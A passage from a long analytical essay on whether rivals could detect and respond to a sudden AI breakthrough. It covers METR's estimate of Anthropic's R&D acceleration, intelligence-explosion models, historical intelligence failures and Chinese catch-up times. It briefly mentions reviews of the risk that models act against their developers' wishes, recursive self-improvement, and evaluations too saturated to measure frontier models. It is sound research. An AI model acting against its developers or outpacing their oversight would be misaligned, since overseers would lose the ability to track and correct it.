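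If he is right, the record of language models is a poor guide to the jump to come, just as the record of ocean liners was a poor guide to the aeroplane. Christiano's argument would still seem to apply, because someone would presumably build a weak brain-like AI before a strong one. Byrnes can answer that the weak version would have to compete with language models that are already good at most things, so nobody would pay for it, and few people would work on it or notice it improving.

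However, language models have shown no sign of levelling off since Byrnes wrote. The ECI was still rising along its steep trend line in autumn 2026. Each advance also narrows the margin by which a new paradigm could surpass language models, and models that can do research might discover the brain-like method themselves, in a large laboratory rather than a basement. The estimate of 30 person-years is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has found. New designs have often needed years of tuning before they worked well at scale, though a method that uses little compute would be quicker to tune. Byrnes's scenario remains possible, and the measured trend is poor evidence against it because it tracks language models rather than new paradigms.

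### What a short record can rule out

Even if the technology stays the same, a few years of data cannot establish that large jumps are rare. Suppose jumps worth at least three years of progress occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λ*n*). Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with an empty record at the usual 95 per cent level:

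**λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

Statisticians call this the rule of three. METR's time-horizon series goes back about seven years and contains no jump of that size, so the rate of such jumps could be as high as 0.43 a year. The table gives the corresponding upper limit for longer records and for records that contain one jump.

| Length of record | Highest yearly rate if there were no jumps | Highest yearly rate if there was one | Chance of a jump in the next three years, at the no-jump ceiling |
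|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.43 | 0.68 | 72% |
| 14 years | 0.21 | 0.34 | 47% |
| 30 years | 0.10 | 0.16 | 26% |
| 300 years | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3% |

These figures are only upper bounds, since we would also expect seven years without a jump if such jumps never happened. AI Impacts found a rate of about 0.001 a year in other technologies, but it was counting much larger jumps, each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The AI record is too short to support a low figure by itself, so one would have to come from a comparison with other fields or from an argument like Christiano's.

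The sizes of past jumps are no better guide. The release of o1-mini in September 2024 put the frontier about ten months ahead of its previous trend. If a jump of at least ten months happens once every seven years, and jumps six times as large are six times as rare, then a jump of at least five years happens once every 42 years. If they are 36 times as rare, it happens about once every 250 years. Both patterns are common in nature, and we can't tell from a single observed jump which one applies.

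The rule of three also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful if AI systems are starting to do the research that produces the progress.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The best public evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

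METR saw the unreleased models' scores but did not try the models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This let METR put models that the company never released on the same chart as public ones.

METR fitted a trend to Anthropic's version of the ECI and checked whether the pace changed in October 2025. It then combined the result with other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, to reach an overall judgement.

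| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no great surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, the estimate changes much more when METR changes its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team was also not unanimous.

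METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra speed in the main analysis, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and the other factors alone to about 1.2 times.

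The lower figure for all developers has at least two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation. He notes that the frontier's pace doubled after reasoning models arrived in 2024 because OpenAI's pace doubled. Anthropic's pace didn't double until late 2025. If AI assistance had sped up the whole field on top of the earlier change, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic may instead have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

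Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration are largely in the redacted evidence, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts properly. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration is mostly a known method spreading from one company to another, and we should not expect it to compound.

The acceleration seems to be more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be explained by one step up, at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to believe. It remains possible that there was a jump followed by a smaller rise in pace, as in dprkay's fit.

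### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported no comparable speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

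Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published at the end of November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements may be accurate, since the laboratory released several models between them and AI can contribute a good deal to progress without speeding it up. But the interview remark is weaker evidence than the October report, which described a measured trend.

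The contrast between the companies suggests that having AI write the code is not enough to speed up progress. Something else must often hold research back, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend largely on what that is.

### When AI research feeds on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, intelligence recursion makes progress accelerate through better algorithms alone, without any increase in compute. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this possibility for Forethought in 2025. Their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles.

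New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and *r* measures whether the research force grows fast enough to make up for this. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1 and more time if *r* is below 1, so *r* = 1 corresponds to the chain-reaction threshold.

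The following figures assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Time for eight doublings, a 256-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 95 months |
| 1.0 | none | 48 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 33 months |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 19 months |

A small difference in *r* therefore separates a slowdown from an explosion, and researchers cannot yet measure *r* accurately. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

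Even the fastest row of the table describes a smooth curve. A rival that measured progress every month would see each doubling arrive sooner than the last, but one that measured it only once a year might mistake the curve for a jump.

### Whether compute holds research back

The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A laboratory with ten times the labour but the same chips may just have longer queues for them. In Eth and Davidson's terms, if labour and compute matter equally, ten times the labour brings only about 3.2 times as much research, and *r* has to exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate.

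Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much AI must already be helping researchers. Training compute contributes to capability but has not sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. She puts this at about 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so she arrives at about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are close, but this is encouraging rather than strong evidence, because the staff voted with emoji reactions and the calculation depends on METR's estimate of AI's share being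 right.

The answer changes if compute is a tighter constraint. Economists describe how tight the constraint is with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. The next table holds compute fixed, gives labour and compute equal weight, and varies the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
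|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.8 (mild bottleneck) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 (strong bottleneck) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The strong bottleneck would cap research at twice its old speed, below the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra thinks Anthropic needed. But with ten times the labour, the mild bottleneck and no ceiling give almost the same result, and they differ clearly only when labour has grown much further. Anthropic's experience in 2026 therefore cannot show whether the acceleration will continue.

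Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches much the same view. He thinks the report rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have defended, but he always found milder, later bottlenecks more plausible. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, and thinks an explosion afterwards is more likely but far from inevitable. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

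Forecasters have had trouble predicting even the early part of this process. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before then. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, both forecasts underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

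### A faster curve or more breakthroughs

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. Such automation could make the existing curve of progress steeper or make breakthroughs more frequent, and the surprise would take a different form in each case.

If AI mostly helps with engineering, such as writing code, repairing failed training runs and adjusting settings, we should expect a steeper curve. Each improvement is small, and having more of them makes progress smoother. If improvements arrive at random and are all about the same size, the yearly total typically varies from its average by 50 per cent when there are four a year on average, and by 16 per cent when there are 40.

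Faster research could make rare discoveries much more likely in any given year. If human researchers would find a certain kind of breakthrough once in 50 years, the chance is about 2 per cent a year. Tripling the speed of the search with AI raises it to about 6 per cent, and a tenfold increase raises it to about 18 per cent. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Claude's discovery of a faster 3SUM algorithm, which experts had missed for decades, is a sign that AI can find things people overlook.

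Compute, however, may be the tightest constraint on large jumps in AI itself. AI agents can try thousands of small experiments using little compute, but a method that works only at scale needs a full-scale training run, which takes as much compute as it did before. Davidson notes that if much algorithmic progress depends on such methods, research could slow considerably once compute stopped growing. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

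The evidence so far is therefore stronger for a steeper curve than for more frequent breakthroughs, but a steeper curve gives a rival less time to respond to any breakthrough. In the earlier example, a rival needed 12 months to respond and the leader was 36 months from an irreversible advantage. At twice the pace, the leader needs only 18 months, which leaves the rival six months to spare. A method worth 12 months of progress at the old rate is worth only six at the new one, but that is enough to use up the rival's whole margin.

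## What a rival can observe of a breakthrough

The third premise is that steady progress gives signs a rival can recognise. For a sign to work as a warning, an outsider must be able to detect it, and somebody on the rival's side must then notice it. Analysts must understand what it means, and the people with the power to act must believe the analysts.

Small chances of failure at each stage add up. If a sign has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each stage it reaches, its chance of getting through all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. More signs improve the odds, but if the same leaders judge every warning and there is a 20 per cent chance that they will dismiss them all, no number of signs can raise the chance of an effective warning above 80 per cent.

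### How governments miss warnings

The United States had many warning signs before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and that Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the relevant evidence was scattered among several agencies, and nobody put it together. Some of it was lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed other evidence, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it.

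The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with familiar dangers rather than likely ones. In a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces, he adds that governments procrastinate and argue among themselves, and that people tend not to rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, which is usually too late.

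In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts (1982) concluded that surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century succeeded mainly because political leaders did not believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services failed to give them. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941, but he thought he could avert it by taking no defensive step that might look provocative. Leaders warned that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI would also have a motive to disbelieve the warning, because accepting it could commit them to a dangerous confrontation.

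Both books start from attacks that surprised their victims, so they cannot show how often warnings work. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. For example, a rival might learn that a breakthrough has happened without learning how large it is, or correctly expect one but get the date badly wrong.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

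American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb but was badly wrong about when it would succeed. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

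CIA analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet atomic bomb programme through published research, but Soviet security tightened until, by March 1948, field officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The analysts turned to the uranium supply, which they thought they could measure. The Soviet Union had little high-grade ore, Britain and the United States had taken control of foreign supplies, and Western governments had restricted exports of equipment. The analysts assumed that these controls were working and relied on prewar geological surveys. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that the surveys did not show.

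Calcium shipments from a German chemical plant were good evidence that the uranium figures were wrong. In January 1947 a source at the plant, in Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed a delivery to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

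That much calcium could yield as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, a rate that in less than four years would have used up all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had. The analysts concluded that the programme was going badly, when they could have concluded that the Soviets had more ore than the surveys indicated. They had noticed the sign and understood what it implied, but did not believe it. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, trusted hard data more than reports from secret sources.

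The analysts' forecast became less accurate with more study. In June 1947 they calculated that, in the worst case, the Soviets could have a bomb in January 1950, about four months after the actual test. Over the following year they increasingly favoured 1953. They based their timetable on the American project, whose scientists had to find out whether a bomb was possible. The Soviets already knew that it was, and they had spies inside the project. Burr (2009) writes that this spying saved them a year or two.

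The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test within days. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Scientists spent more than two weeks confirming the result, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The CIA's analysts were so cut off from this work that on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, they issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

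An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of those air filters. Both sides may be unable to tell when AI has started to improve itself, and people may take a long time to agree that it has. Even in 1949, with radioactive dust as evidence, some senior American officials would not at first accept that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly.

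### What each sign can reveal

A rival in AI has several kinds of evidence to watch, and each leaves out something important.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data centres and power use | How much compute the leader has | How much capability the leader gets from it |
| Hiring and publication | Which kinds of research interest the leader | Whatever the leader decides to keep secret |
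| Released models | Capability that anyone can test | Models in use only inside the company |
| Scientific results from unreleased models | One new thing that an unseen model can do | The method, the cost and the failed attempts |
| Spying | Possibly the method itself | Whatever the spy cannot reach |

In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that the MAIM proposal puts too much weight on chips, compute and data centres. He proposes a "second big three" of algorithms, architectures and data methods, which could matter as much. Earlier estimates partly support him. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms add the equivalent of another 2.8-fold, algorithms account for about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, a share that an observer counting only chips would miss.

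But the observer could assume that algorithms will keep improving at their usual rate. The best models between 2022 and 2025 also owed most of their performance to compute, according to Mertens and colleagues, so counting chips would have been a fair guide to who was ahead. Arnold's argument is strongest for a sudden private breakthrough. A rival that counted the leader's chips to within 20 per cent but did not know about a tenfold gain from a new algorithm would still underestimate the leader's effective compute by a factor of about ten.

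A new algorithm leaves few physical traces because it is a change to software. A data centre needs land, a large power supply and many chips, and it takes months or years to build, with many outside companies involved. But a new training method can run on chips the developer already owns, using about as much power as before. Early tests would be hard to pick out from the many other small experiments in a large laboratory. If the method is efficient enough, the developer might need only hours to match its last major model.

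Using the method at full scale may leave more evidence. A developer that wants the best possible model must use a large share of its chips for weeks, and may have to delay other projects or limit service to customers. If the method needs more memory or faster connections between chips, the developer may change its hardware orders. It may also start buying a different kind of data or hiring people with unusual skills. If the method works better at larger scale, the developer has another reason to build data centres, though these would probably open after the jump. All these signs also have ordinary explanations, so a rival that reacted to each one would have many false alarms.

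A halt in publication can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar halt would be harder to notice in AI today because the leading American companies already keep most of their methods secret.

Released models are the easiest sign for a rival to interpret, but the developer decides whether and when to release them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Mowshowitz noted that the clearest evidence of Anthropic's recent acceleration also came from internal models, which a rival could not test.

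Developers sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done. For example, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was experimental and not available to the public. Such a result is easier to believe than most other signs of progress because outside mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model. It is still weak evidence of an algorithmic breakthrough, since the developer may have used far more compute than usual. Developers also choose which results to announce, and one that wanted to conceal its progress would announce none.

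Arnold expects some states to spread false information that understates their progress. He also thinks the United States and China face different difficulties in observing each other. When he wrote in August 2025, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, so China had many places to watch, but their security was poor. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, but leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models' weights, which lets American specialists examine the models directly.

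### Whether DeepSeek-R1 was a hidden breakthrough

Arnold's main example is officials' surprise at DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. He quotes The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and security publication, which took senior policymakers' surprise as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. That may be right, but according to Betts, policymakers can be just as surprised after a warning, because they may not have believed it.

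Specialists had public signs of R1 before its release. DeepSeek had released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that described the design and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understated the cost of the whole project. OpenAI's o1 models had already shown that training a model to reason in writing could work. Even so, many leading AI developers said R1 surprised them.

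That January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 was about what one would expect from the normal fall in costs. He was defending American restrictions on chip exports to China and had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but his argument fits the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. At that rate, a company that matches a somewhat older model should need less compute than its developer did.

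R1 was not a jump at the frontier on the ECI, because it did not pass the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. DeepSeek was also behind on METR's measurements. An updated R1 from May 2025 had a time horizon of about half an hour, while Claude Opus 4, released the same month, had one of nearly an hour and a half. R1 may have been a larger step for Chinese AI, or in capability per dollar, but neither measures how far the frontier moved.

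R1 therefore supports Arnold's claim that better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. It is a poor example of a hidden breakthrough, because DeepSeek published its methods and let anyone download the model. The warning failed mainly at the later stages, when officials had to understand and believe evidence that was already public. They would have much less evidence if the leader kept its work secret.

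### Whether the developer's own staff get a warning

People inside a laboratory can see its unreleased models and training data, so they should recognise a dangerous change before any outsider. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that they may still be unsure for months. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. As Cotra explains, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

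- The company's models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
- AI doing the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

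On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, 16 weeks had passed since 15 July. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they progressed as much in that time as they would have in 32 weeks at the earlier pace. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that the company had already met it.

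One reason for the uncertainty is that Anthropic's tests could no longer measure improvements in its models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's previous report, from February 2026. The models had already reached the top of the tests, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the survey adequately supported calling the risk very low. The problem remained in August, when a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

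METR's tests were also reaching their limit. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. They changed their minds only after 11 weeks with the company's records and researchers.

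A single breakthrough might be easier for insiders to recognise than the change of slope METR was looking for. A change of slope takes months of data to confirm, whereas a large jump would appear in test results as soon as the first full-sized training run finished. The researchers might have had promising small experiments for months before that, but many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. So even the inventors may not know they have made a breakthrough until shortly before it takes effect.

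### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, but most of the key evidence was redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

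Anthropic had been less restrictive with a review of another part of the August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that models might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but it removed nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because this review was lighter and based only on the company's internal report. Still, it makes sense that a developer would guard most closely the evidence that would most help a rival catch up.

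Outsiders did get a warning, because anyone could read that a leading laboratory was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But they could not examine the reasons for thinking so, or rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which would give a rival government much less cause for alarm. Officials already inclined to dismiss the warning could also point out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and so had a reason to look impressive.

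The warning also depended on the leader's cooperation, because Anthropic chose to let METR inspect it. A state project, or a company determined to hide a breakthrough, could refuse an inspection.

### Leaks, spies and staff who leave

A rival can learn of a breakthrough even if the leader doesn't disclose it, because researchers change jobs and talk to friends in other companies. Arnold describes security as "shockingly lax" even at the biggest Western laboratories, though he sees some signs of improvement. An algorithm is only information, so it is hard to see from a satellite but easy to leak. A researcher who understands the idea can explain it in conversation, without copying any files.

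The history of the atomic bomb supports this reply. Soviet intelligence could see into the American programme, even though American analysts could not see into the Soviet one. Spies at the British Embassy told Moscow how the United States had detected the 1949 Soviet test.

How much a rival can count on leaks depends on how many people know the secret and how soon the rival needs to hear it. Suppose each person who knows about a breakthrough has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

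| People who know | Chance of a leak within a month | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 33% |
| 200 | 29% | 98% |

The 2 per cent is an invented figure, and a spy already in place would report much sooner, but the pattern does not depend on the exact number. A large laboratory will probably fail to keep a breakthrough secret for a year, though it may well keep it secret for the few weeks needed to train a much better model. If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a breakthrough.

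If a breakthrough leaked, a rival's analysts would still have to pick out the true rumour from the false ones, because people in the AI industry often hint at dramatic advances. The rival's leaders might then doubt it for the same reasons that Stalin doubted the warnings he received. Stolen code would be much more convincing, because the rival could run it on its own chips and measure the gain.

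## How long a rival has to respond

The fourth premise is that a rival that has seen and believed a warning has enough time to respond before the warning window closes. No government has openly sabotaged a frontier AI project or signed a treaty to stop one, so those responses have no track record. There is more evidence on how long it takes to build a system as good as the leader's, because Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models some months after their release.

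### How long Chinese developers have taken to catch up

Catch-up time is how long a follower takes to reach a capability level the leader has already reached. We can measure it with September 2026 data from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The reasoning models that set records on the index were all American, and for each one we can count the days until a Chinese model first scored at least as high.

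| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (with o1-preview) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 220 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 116 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 243 | 8.0 |
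| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 182 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 182 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 217 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 161 | 5.3 |

The average is 197 days, or about six and a half months. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to pass that level, had come out 133 days earlier.

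A single row can easily be wrong by a month or two. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.6 points of matching o3 after 229 days, a gap well within the error of either score. A slightly higher score would have cut that row from 286 days to 229. The average is also probably too low, because it includes only records that were later matched. By mid-August 2026, no Chinese model had reached the level of GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, which were then 161, 112 and 65 days old.

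The first row is the most relevant to a breakthrough, because o1-mini and o1-preview introduced reasoning models and brought the clearest jump in the record. DeepSeek matched them faster than Chinese developers matched most of the ordinary advances that followed. R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, the model DeepSeek built it on, which is the same gain o1-mini made over the best earlier American model. The new method evidently worked about as well for DeepSeek as for OpenAI. But OpenAI had released its models and publicly described what they did, so DeepSeek knew what to aim for.

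### Why estimates of the gap differ

Published estimates of how far China is behind the United States vary much more than the table suggests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's release had reset the race overnight, although American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, based on METR's time horizons. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared open models with closed ones, so its figure does not strictly measure the gap between the countries. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect.

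Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained for those. Eight months is therefore the more believable figure for this model, though Epoch's index ranks three other Chinese models from the same month slightly higher.

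Kimi K3's results are just as uneven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) put it about one and a half months behind on an index from Artificial Analysis and about five months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 does well. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but none of the 35 covered hacking or the hardest mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

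Hacking may be the capability that matters most to a rival government, and the gap there has been wide. In a joint test by the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, with 41 software flaws to exploit, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so in about 20 cases. But the gap is narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

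Old tests can also distort a comparison. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so nobody should use a fixed set to compare models from different years. Once the leader nears the maximum score, the follower appears to catch up even if the leader is still improving.

Some estimates measure the gap in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low gap of about 3 per cent. We can infer little about catch-up time from a percentage unless we know how fast scores are rising. Kimi K3's ECI score was also about 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5's, which is more than four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

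The remaining confusion is between two ways of measuring the gap in time. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If a follower gaining ten points a year is seven points behind a leader gaining 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is six months and the forward-looking gap is 8.4 months.

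Most headlines report how far behind a model is, but a rival planning a response needs to know how long it will take to catch up. scaling01 estimated both in July. It put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It also estimated that the general Chinese trend would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview from its announcement in April, while the trends of Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai would take a little under nine. These are extrapolations from a few models, and the score for Mythos is itself an estimate.

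Averages over longer periods fall between these figures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. It also found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, from January to May 2026. The frontier usually takes about seven months to gain eight points, but it was advancing faster than usual in early 2026, which explains part of the difference.

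### What the public record leaves out

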